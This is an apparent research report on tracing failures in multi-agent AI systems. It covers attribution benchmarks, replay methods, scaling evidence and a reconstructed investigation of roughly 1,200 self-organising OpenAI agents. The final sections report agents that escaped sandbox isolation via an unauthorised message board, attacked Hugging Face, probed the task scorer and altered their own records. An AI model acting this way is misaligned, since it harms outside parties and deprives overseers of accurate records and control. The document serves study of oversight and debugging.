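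Next, EMFA turns the log into a dependency graph. Each step is a node, and an edge runs from a step to any later step that uses information from it. In the example, the edges run from the planner's request to the searcher's report, then to the verifier's approval, and then to the submission. A longer log would also contain steps that didn't influence the answer, and EMFA drops these by following the edges back from the final step.

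The language model then goes through the remaining steps in chronological order. It marks where an error enters, where a later step passes it on or changes it, and where an agent corrects it. Here the searcher introduces the error, and the verifier passes it on. A separate search checks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress, because a team can waste its whole run this way without passing on a wrong fact.

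Each search contributes at most two candidates. For each one, the model does a counterfactual check of whether a minimal repair to that step would have prevented the failure. If several repairs would have worked, EMFA applies fixed rules about responsibility, which for example distinguish the agent that wrote a bad plan from the agents that carried it out. In the example, EMFA should choose the searcher, which is correct for the decisive error but wrong under TraceElephant's definition.

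Removing the search for loops cut step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 50% to 33%, and removing the search for spreading errors cut it on the Magentic-One runs from 33% to 2%. But EMFA's lead over CHIEF is small, amounting to two runs out of 58 on the Magentic-One set. EMFA also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, so its prompts and rules may suit GPT-4o in particular.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for its graph, drawing an edge between two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. This filters out coincidences, but it can also discard real causes. If two searchers independently report the same wrong figure, removing either report would not stop the verifier from approving it, so neither report would count as necessary and neither would get an edge.

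Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) tested three, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by showing them the log one step at a time. They found the step that caused the failure in 11% to 32% of runs, depending on the model and which part of Who&When or TraceElephant was used.

### Checking labels against restarts

The counterfactual check in EMFA is a language model's judgment, which is not tested by rerunning the system. The labels in Who&When are also judgments. Shen and colleagues compared such judgments with measurements, using a coding agent that worked alone on 150 real software bugs. They picked 47 failed runs on bugs that the agent solved in some attempts but not others, and restarted the agent from various points in each run, about 331 times per run. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the logs and marked the first mistake.

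The models gave 162 labels. For 107 of them, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labelled step. Only seven labels were at the step where the chance fell most, and 43 came after the point of no return. Two of the models also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator was somewhat less likely to find mistakes in successful runs, but of the ten human labels that Shen and colleagues tested, five were also at steps where the chance of success did not fall.

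The result shows that the labels are poor guides for deciding when to restart. Restarting at the measured best point raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a model's label lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The labels could still be right about which error was decisive, because the measurement compares each action with what the agent would usually do at that point. If an agent makes the same mistake on every attempt, its chance of success is already zero before the mistake, so the mistake doesn't lower it. Correcting that mistake might still rescue the run, so it could be the decisive error.

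*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces a benchmark that accepts several plausible causes for a failure, and argues that language models seem bad at attribution largely because earlier benchmarks accepted only one. The doubtful labels in Who&When support this. But in the restart experiment, the models disagreed with a measurement that didn't rely on annotators, so imperfect labels are probably not the whole explanation.

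### Editing a step and replaying the run

DoVer, a method by Ma and colleagues, tests suspected causes of a failure. It splits a failed run into trials, starting a new one wherever the team makes a new plan. A language model suggests the faulty step in each trial and writes an edit to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. DoVer then restores the state saved just before that step, applies the edit and lets the team continue. It runs each edit three times.

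A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but get little further than before. The table leaves out partly validated hypotheses, where the agents made progress but fewer than two runs succeeded.

| Tasks | Edited trials | Successful reruns | Validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
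| AssistantBench tasks from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA tasks from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

For comparison, Ma and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite the final answer, or gave the agents one more round with feedback. Neither method fixed any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When, which suggests that the point of intervention in a run matters.

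Many tests were inconclusive because the agents could not carry out the edit. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. Editing the orchestrator's messages could not fix this. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases.

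A successful edit shows how to repair a run, but not necessarily what caused it to fail. For example, clearer instructions may let a team work around a weak agent. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each rescue the same run, and conclude that it is often a mistake to look for a single step that caused the failure.

Randomness makes these tests harder to interpret, since a failed run may succeed when rerun without any edit. If unedited reruns succeed 20% of the time, a useless edit has about a 10% chance of at least two successes in three runs, in which case DoVer would record it as validated. A developer would need roughly 40 reruns with the edit and 40 without it to reliably distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one.

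Exact replay would remove this noise, but it is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated task at 24 points and continued it from each one, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The task's tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always matched each other, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the failure rate was 5%, and at 20 of the 24 when it was 20%.

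The original process had already used part of its sequence of random numbers, but the copies restarted the sequence. Saving the position in the sequence removed every difference. A developer who only compared the copies with each other would have thought the replay was exact. Comparing final outcomes would not have revealed the problem either, because they were the same every time. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including DoVer, comes with a reported measurement of how closely its replays match the original. Exact replay may be impossible with a model rented from another company, in which case developers have to compare success rates over many runs instead.

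The test on TraceElephant used less computation by rerunning the team from at most three suspected steps and checking only the next three steps for improvement. Accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 runs.

Shared files add a further problem. If a searcher's wrong figure has led another agent to write a wrong table, correcting the searcher's message in the log does not correct the table. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the developer has to go back to before it happened and restore the files too. The state of the files can make a large difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each bug came with clean code, but 36.5% when the agents inherited the results of earlier repairs.

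### Failures without a decisive agent

All of these benchmarks come from systems in which one agent acts at each step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that every run in Who&When and TraceElephant also has exactly one labelled agent and step. The first round of the two-server example breaks both assumptions. All 100 agents choose the first server at once. If the operator counts the round as a success only when no job waits, no single agent's choice accounts for the failure.

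Correcting any one agent would still leave 39 jobs waiting, so there is no decisive error or decisive agent. When no single correction would prevent the failure, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction reduces it most. Here, correcting any one agent shortens the queue by one job, so all 100 agents tie.

The step at which failure becomes inevitable depends on which continuations count as possible. If the agents must follow their rule, failure is inevitable before any of them sends a job. If they may choose freely, it becomes inevitable when the 61st job goes to the first server, which would make the 61st agent responsible. But the agents act concurrently, so their order in the log is arbitrary, and another equally valid log would put a different agent 61st. The probabilities of Shen and colleagues don't identify the step either, because the agents' rule is deterministic and the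 probability of success is therefore zero throughout and never drops. Shen and colleagues call such a task "doomed" from the start, with no failure step to locate.

Looking for a set of agents, rather than a single agent, gets closer to an answer. Moving any 40 agents to the second server would clear the queue, and no smaller group would do. The developer can conclude that the repair has to change the behaviour of many agents, but not which ones, since there are about 10<sup>28</sup> groups of 40 and all of them work equally well. The developer also can't list the faulty agents in the way that Jiang and colleagues propose, because all 100 did the same thing with the same information, so either all of them are faulty or none is. Correcting them all in the same way would leave 40 jobs waiting at the second server instead.

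Blaming the shared rule is more useful, because a developer can change the rule and measure the effect. If even-numbered agents used one server and odd-numbered agents used the other, no job would wait. The old rule would also work if the agents chose one after another and saw each new job in the queue, so one could equally blame the out-of-date information. The cause is then the combination of the rule and the conditions in which the agents apply it, and a developer could fix the failure by changing either.

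The same reasoning applies to the compiler team whose 16 agents all fixed the same bug and overwrote each other's work. If one agent had been given a different bug, the other 15 would still have overwritten each other. Language-model agents don't follow a short written rule that developers could replace, but developers can change the prompts or how the team divides its work, then compare success rates over many runs. Cemri and colleagues did something similar when they redesigned existing teams, with gains of 9.4% and 15.6%. Such an average shows that the new design is better, but not why any particular run failed.

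We can't conclude that most failures are like this. In the population example, correcting either the searcher or the verifier alone would have been enough, so that run has two possible culprits. Existing benchmarks can't show how common failures with no single culprit are, such as the first round of the two-server example, because annotators have to name an agent and planted errors come with a culprit. To find out, researchers would have to collect natural failures, correct each suspected agent separately and together with others, and allow a label for the team's shared rules when no single correction works.

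## Evidence on how the difficulty grows with the size of a system

Most of the failed runs in these benchmarks come from teams of a few agents. Deployed systems may have more agents, more channels between them, longer runs, more kinds of agent, or more frequent changes of members and software versions. Each makes debugging harder for its own reasons, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

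### Counting the possibilities

A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 groups of one or more agents that might have caused an outcome together.

| Agents | Pairs | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | about 10<sup>361</sup> |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 10<sup>3,010</sup> |

Timing adds more possibilities. If two agents each do three things in a fixed order and neither waits for the other, the six events can happen in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 different orders. With three such agents, there are 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 possible orders.

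These counts give an upper limit on how much an investigator might have to search, but they don't measure how hard the search is. The 100 agents in the two-server example have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible groups, yet one short equation explains the swing. The fault in the tunnel example is easy to miss even though the two trains form only one pair.

Communication also rules out many orders. If one agent's first event is sending a message and the other's first event is receiving it, only 10 of the 20 orders remain. After a failure, the investigator needs to consider only the orders that fit the record. The full count matters more to a developer who wants to know in advance whether any order could cause a failure.

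In a large team, most pairs of agents may never communicate. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 2 to 100 language-model agents. With the model DeepSeek-V3.1, teams of two sent an average of 2.8 messages per sender-recipient pair, and teams of 100 sent 0.14. At most 14% of the pairs in the teams of 100 can therefore have carried a message, and an investigator with a complete record could ignore the rest.

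### More agents

In Silo-Bench, each agent received part of the data and had to give an answer that depended on all of it, such as the largest number or a sorted list. Liu and colleagues ran 1,620 experiments, covering every combination of 30 tasks, six team sizes, three models and three ways of communicating. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61% of the time in teams of two and 18% of the time in teams of 100. On the hardest tasks, where any agent's data may affect any part of the answer, it never succeeded in teams of 50 or more.

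The total data grew with the team, so the tasks also became harder. To separate this effect from that of team size, Liu and colleagues gave all the data to a single agent and compared its success rate with the team's. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

| Team size | Easiest tasks (single agent, team) | Hardest tasks (single agent, team) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82% | 80%, 41% |
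| 10 | 77%, 51% | 60%, 9% |
| 50 | 33%, 18% | 27%, 0% |
| 100 | 20%, 10% | 10%, 0% |

Much of the decline would have happened even if the agents had not needed to coordinate. But the team also lost a growing share of the single agent's successes, rising from 15% to 50% on the easiest tasks and from 49% to 100% on the hardest.

Large teams can also fail in several ways at once. In one run, 100 agents had to compute a checksum, and 86 settled on one answer while the other 14 submitted 11 different ones. In another task, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. Correcting that agent would not have fixed any different mistakes made by others.

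*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also reports that when teams grew from 10 to 20 agents, efficiency per agent fell from 95% to 30% with GPT-5-mini and from 45% to 18% with o3, although total output generally rose for competent models. In Riedl's number-guessing game, each added member cut the odds of success by about 8%. All these figures measure performance rather than the time needed to find a fault. They suggest that larger teams give developers more failures to explain, but they don't show how much harder each one is to explain.

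### Robots that hold back a swarm

Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the expectation that larger groups cope better with faults because other members can take over. They used ten small robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can detect only whether the beacon's light reaches it. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this moves the whole swarm towards the beacon. The effect needs at least five robots, since no robot can sense the beacon's direction by itself.

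Bjerknes and Winfield made robots fail during the trials and measured how long the swarm took to leave them behind. If the failure had not slowed the swarm down, it would have needed 328 seconds. With one completely dead robot, it took only slightly longer, 387 seconds, because the others steered around it. But when a robot's motors failed and it kept signalling, the others stayed attracted to it, and the swarm needed 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs. Some healthy robots got stuck beside the faulty ones even though the healthy robots were following their rules correctly.

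The result for larger swarms comes from a model rather than trials. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N and a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time it needs to leave a failed robot behind is proportional to N. In the trials with ten robots, this time was about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm works as long as at least 90% of its robots do, and that each robot runs for an average of eight hours before failing.

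With 40 robots, the swarm takes almost an hour to escape. Each robot has about an 11.5% chance of failing in that time, so the expected number of failures is 4.6, but the swarm can tolerate only four. Its reliability is therefore about 0.5, compared with 0.9 for 20 robots. If the robots ran for 24 hours on average before failing, a swarm of 70 would have a reliability of 0.9.

This result depends largely on the 90% threshold, which Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge may not hold for larger swarms. If five working robots were enough in a swarm of any size, the same formula would give a swarm of 40 almost perfect reliability. The trials are stronger evidence that partial failures do more harm than complete ones. An agent that keeps sending wrong messages resembles the robot that keeps signalling more than the dead one.

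Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need something like an immune system, in which robots detect faulty neighbours and limit their influence. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes dealing with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all cases tested, this worked at least as well as waiting for a failure.

### More channels between agents

Extra channels between agents give an error more ways to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments that plant an error in the first agent's instructions and track how many agents in the team adopt it. In a chain, the error moves from one agent to the next, so an investigator can trace it back. An agent with several neighbours may pick it up from any of them. If each neighbour that has adopted the error has a 20% chance of passing it on, the agent's risk is 49% with three such neighbours and 89% with ten. With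 ten, the investigator also has ten possible sources to consider.

But agents can use the same channels to correct each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared four team structures with a single agent, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including web research, finance and programming. One model was unavailable for two of the sets, which left 260 configurations. Prompts, tools and the total computing budget were the same throughout.

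In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs and checks the other agents. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct links between the other agents. A turn in the table is one round of reasoning and response.

| Structure | Success rate | Turns | Error factor from traces | Coordination failures |
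|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | – |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues define the factor of 17.2 as the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the text in the traces. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent already fails on 53% of tasks. Going by the success rates, independent teams fail about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams about equally often. The factor is highest for independent teams, which is odd because they have no coordination that could fail. It also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures (p = 0.658).

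*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the factors 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about how errors add up. Suppose that n agents work on separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and any uncaught error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most n times p. With ten agents and p = 2%, the probability of failure is 18%. An orchestrator that catches three quarters of the errors reduces it to 5%. But Kim and colleagues' largest teams had nine agents, for which the theorem allows a factor of at most nine, so the factor of 17.2 must measure something other than this increase in the probability of failure.

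Error rates for particular kinds of error are more useful for debugging. Agents left out established information in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones, so the orchestrator helped. Adding direct links between agents in a team with an orchestrator raised coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%. A developer can often find an omission in one agent's trace, but a coordination failure involves at least two agents.

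Larger teams also produce longer records. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows roughly as n<sup>1.72</sup>, and their formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents. The formula is a rough guide even for small teams, since three agents averaged 11 turns when they worked independently and 26 when they debated. Extending it to thousands of agents would be unwise.

### Longer runs

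In a longer run, the investigator has more errors to consider as the possible cause of failure. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, about 7.6 per run. One error in each run was critical. Of the others, the agents later repaired 62%, while 31% lasted until the end and 7% had no effect on later decisions. An investigator therefore can't identify the critical error just by looking for unrepaired ones.

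Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of seven models that only read the log, found the critical step in 53% of customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and in 17% of coding runs, which averaged 120. People also agreed less about the coding runs, scoring 0.67 compared with 0.91 for customer service, where 1 is perfect agreement. Length can't fully explain the difference, because the same model found the critical step in only 19% of simulated household tasks, which averaged 60 steps.

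Using a small language model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear relation between log length and accuracy in the CaptainAgent runs from the Who&When benchmark. Those runs average only about nine steps. In the Magentic-One runs, which average 52 steps, finding the exact step was particularly difficult when the log was very long.

### More kinds of agent and faster turnover

If all agents are copies of one program, a developer who understands one knows something about all of them. With k kinds of agent there are k(k + 1)/2 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same kind, so five kinds give 15 kinds of pair to test instead of one. Results can also depend on which kind holds which role. Kim and colleagues found that a weaker Anthropic model directing stronger ones scored 42% on web research, while a team of only strong models scored 32%. With OpenAI's and Google's models, mixing weak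 and strong agents under an orchestrator made results worse.

Different kinds of agent may also have different owners. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, warns that the information needed to reconstruct a failure may be split between many agents' contexts. According to the framework, better record-keeping should help, except where harm results from many individually reasonable actions and no single step is decisive. This may be too optimistic about failures that do have a decisive step, since a language model given full records still didn't find the right step in most TraceElephant runs.

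Agents can also join and leave during a run. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a talk by Clement Pang, who develops a system for organising many agents. Long-running agents in that system can retire after passing their knowledge to a new agent. The history of one role is then spread over several traces, and an error may enter during a handover. To find it, the investigator needs a record of which agent held the role at each point.

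Software versions change too. If five components can each run in either of two versions, there are 32 possible combinations, and a fault may occur in only one of them. Old versions may also become unavailable. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues could not test it on two of their sets of tasks. A developer whose run had failed on that model could no longer repeat it with a correction.

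### The size of current deployments

Operators already run teams much larger than those in most controlled studies. A team of 16 agents wrote a compiler in early 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) used an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI to produce METR's report on the incident (2026).

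Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 autonomous agents in September to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce. Reading the messages at one every ten seconds would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so the messages were probably only a small part of their output.

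People often leave the organisation of such teams to the agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) had expected that people would need to design the structure carefully, as they do for a company, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large swarms will greatly increase what AI can do. If Naam is right, companies may have less reason to keep enlarging their swarms, but existing swarms still need debugging.

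### What can make large systems manageable

Redundancy can offset some of the difficulty that more agents add. If three agents each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong at most 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% if they always make the same mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that larger models tend towards near-total consensus and correct few errors, whereas small models stay more independent. Extra copies of a large model may therefore protect against errors less than the same number of independent agents would.

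Large groups can also have steadier averages. If agents choose between two options by tossing coins, the share choosing the first typically varies by about 5 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.5 points with 10,000, so a monitor could detect a much smaller change in the larger group. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that efficiency gains generally follow the classic scaling laws of distributed computing when agents' tasks are assigned in advance.

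This steadiness disappears if agents copy each other. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and began to agree without being rewarded for it. If everyone ends on one option in half the runs and on the other in the rest, the average share for each option is 50%, which matches none of the runs. Averages are also less useful when the models change often.

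The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1962 that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. An investigator can then study each group almost separately and treat the others in summary. If 1,200 agents form 60 such groups of 20, there are 11,400 pairs of agents within groups and 1,770 pairs of groups to examine, instead of 719,400 pairs of agents. This reduces the difficulty from both extra agents and extra channels, provided that the groups stay fairly separate.

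That condition can fail. OpenAI's mathematics agents could communicate only within their groups, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, but the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 members. Investigators would have to identify any smaller groups within it from the record. In the July incident, the sandboxes were supposed to keep agents apart, but the message board connected them.

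Sometimes an operator can check the result without understanding how the group produced it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This kind of check works for a group of any size if somebody can state precisely what counts as success, but it doesn't reveal whether the agents did anything unwanted along the way.

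AI analysts can read far more of the record than people can, which makes them most useful for long runs with many messages. Their accuracy also depends on how the record is presented to them. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one AI agent turns the log into a graph of influences and another explores the graph while checking the original entries. With the same underlying model, this raised accuracy in finding the faulty step from 46.4% to 55.2%. The test used the short CaptainAgent runs, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would handle millions of messages.

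## Two investigations of agents that organised themselves unplanned

In 2026, researchers twice investigated how large groups of OpenAI's agents had organised themselves without anyone planning it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research studied the first case from inside the company. In August, they reported on the roughly 1,200 agents that had shared an unauthorised message board in July. In September, four outside researchers described a group that had used a public wiki. The researchers could read the agents' posts but did not have their transcripts, which also record the agents' reasoning and actions.

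### From isolated agents to coordinators

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tests. About 700 of those that found the board went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

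An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help with a task it had judged impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted the second part of its name. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over its work.

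PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that the investigators could trace to PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

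One project shows how delegation worked. On 9 July, an agent proposed experiments to find out how the scorer worked, which was the program that marked the tasks. A few agents tried, but the effort soon faded. PHASEONE[big] later read their reports and put two agents, then a third, in charge of the project. It told them to recruit agents near the end of their budgets, since an experiment could make a volunteer fail its own task. After many failures on 10 July, one recruit, with technical help from several other agents, sent back a small piece of information about the scorer.

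The result resembles the tree of contractors in the contract net protocol, except that nobody had written the procedure for handing out work. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Tomer Simon (2026) compares both incidents with how people organise themselves in disasters. Simon calls the structure a hierarchy, but only in the sense that some agents delegated work for a time and others accepted it. There is no evidence of stable ranks or of a way to enforce orders.

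Many agents also joined the attack without receiving an order. The investigators had AI analysts tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the hour when the most agents did, allowing several motives per agent. The analysts tagged 97 agents with an interest in the scorer, but only 25 with an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators did not have time to check these tags closely.

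At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, for reasons the investigators could not determine. By morning, all eleven agents that an AI analyst had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped, and activity fell sharply. The drop doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because many other agents stopped at the same time.

### Rules that the agents made for each other

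The agents developed norms for managing shared files and equipment. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and they treated some agents as the owners of particular resources. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

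The norms often worked less well. One agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none had replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. METR counted 3,810 coordination messages, but an investigator can't tell from such a count whether agents obeyed a rule, and has to check what they did next.

The history of mailboxes shows how hard it can be to tell invention from imitation. A mailbox was a folder where agents could leave messages for one particular agent. The first that the investigators know of dates from the evening of 9 July, and nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a different agent found the main list too crowded and created an inbox. In its recorded reasoning, it called this a new convention, so the investigators believe it had not seen the earlier mailbox. The idea then spread, and the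 transcripts show another agent inspecting an existing inbox and copying its design. Someone who saw only the board could easily have concluded that the second inventor had copied the first.

On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Soon afterwards, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Each of them published a key and then attached signatures that only the holder of the matching secret key could produce. Others could check that messages signed with the same key came from the same sender, but not who that sender was. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the messages on the board. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without doing so.

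### How the investigators reconstructed the organisation

OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Most board entries were pieces of files that agents had split up. After reassembling these, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators first sorted the board's entries by matching text patterns. For example, they counted an entry labelled ASK as a question and one labelled PLAN or CLAIM as coordination. This categorised about 93% of entries, mainly because file fragments made up 87% of the total. Of the roughly 152,000 other entries, more than half stayed uncategorised, and the investigators suspect that most of these were file fragments too.

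To find out who had influenced whom, the investigators had to link each message to its writer and readers. An AI analyst read every transcript in sections. For each section, it listed the five most important messages the agent wrote and the ten most important it read. Matching these lists across transcripts linked writers to readers. Suppose one transcript shows that agent A posted an assignment, and another shows that agent B read it and then gave part of the work to agent C. The investigators can then trace C's work back to A, even if C never read anything A wrote.

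The analyst also rated how much each message changed what its reader did, and a second AI model sorted the messages by project. The resulting database had about 110,000 entries, more than the number of messages on the board. METR thinks this is partly because the database included messages that agents tried and failed to post.

The investigators checked how complete their records were by tracing messages. They picked 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended too early. METR concludes that the agents in its set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contain slightly more than 90% of it. "Well over" is a little strong, since tracing 99 of the 100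 messages to an agent is still compatible with a true share of about 95%.

The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each step. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that displays the date, and estimated the times of the steps in between by spacing them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 40 steps later, 10:20, the tenth step would be timed at 10:05. But if the first step had taken 15 minutes and the rest had been quick, the tenth would actually have happened at about 10:16.

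To test this method, they hid times they knew and estimated them from the others. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But most of these tests were easy, because known times tend to be close together. OpenAI also supplied the true times of ten actions that fell between known times, and the estimates for these were correct to within a few minutes.

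Estimates like these can usually place an action in the right hour, but they can't show which of two agents acted first if they acted within seconds of each other. If one agent had read the other's message, the order can be determined without a clock, as in Lamport's method.

The investigators also ran 12 classifier sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, explained each relevant entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions.

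The results depended heavily on the definitions. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their own records, while earlier estimates using looser definitions gave about 50%. The sweeps also produced false alarms: of ten apparent cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, only three to six were real, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

One sweep looked for team structures and coordination, but the investigators had no time to read much of its output. Their account of how the agents organised themselves therefore relies mainly on traced messages, small samples and individual cases. It shows convincingly that coordinators and delegation existed, but not how common each kind of team was or how long teams lasted.

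### What the first transcripts left out

For the first two of their three visits to OpenAI, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. Of 100 random messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three in this set. A more detailed search by OpenAI found the writers of six. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and could trace 25% of them to the set. Allowing for some missed matches, the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

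Before the third visit, OpenAI collected 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, by searching for any agent that had used the board. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the large projects, but learned from these transcripts that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its writer, they concluded that it usually did.

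With the fuller set, they also established the order of events in the large projects and found that some agents had altered parts of their own records. An earlier search for deception had missed this.

The first set was also probably biased, because a search for signs of an attack is more likely to find transcripts from agents that took part in it. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58%, joined the attack. If all 285 transcripts had come from attackers, an investigator who treated them as a random sample would have estimated participation at 100% and missed the agents that maintained shared files or refused to join.

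Even the full set starts too late to show where the group's habits came from. Agents had been using improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI says it erased one on 6 July, when it replaced the software the board ran on. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date, in which an agent appeared to describe another as coordinating.

A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain some of what happened. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not allow it to investigate this. Nobody planned this particular organisation, but training may have predisposed the agents to organise themselves.

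### Cost, unreliable analysts and OpenAI's terms

In their six days at OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for its models, or roughly $300 per transcript. Their AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves, but could not check most of the analysis.

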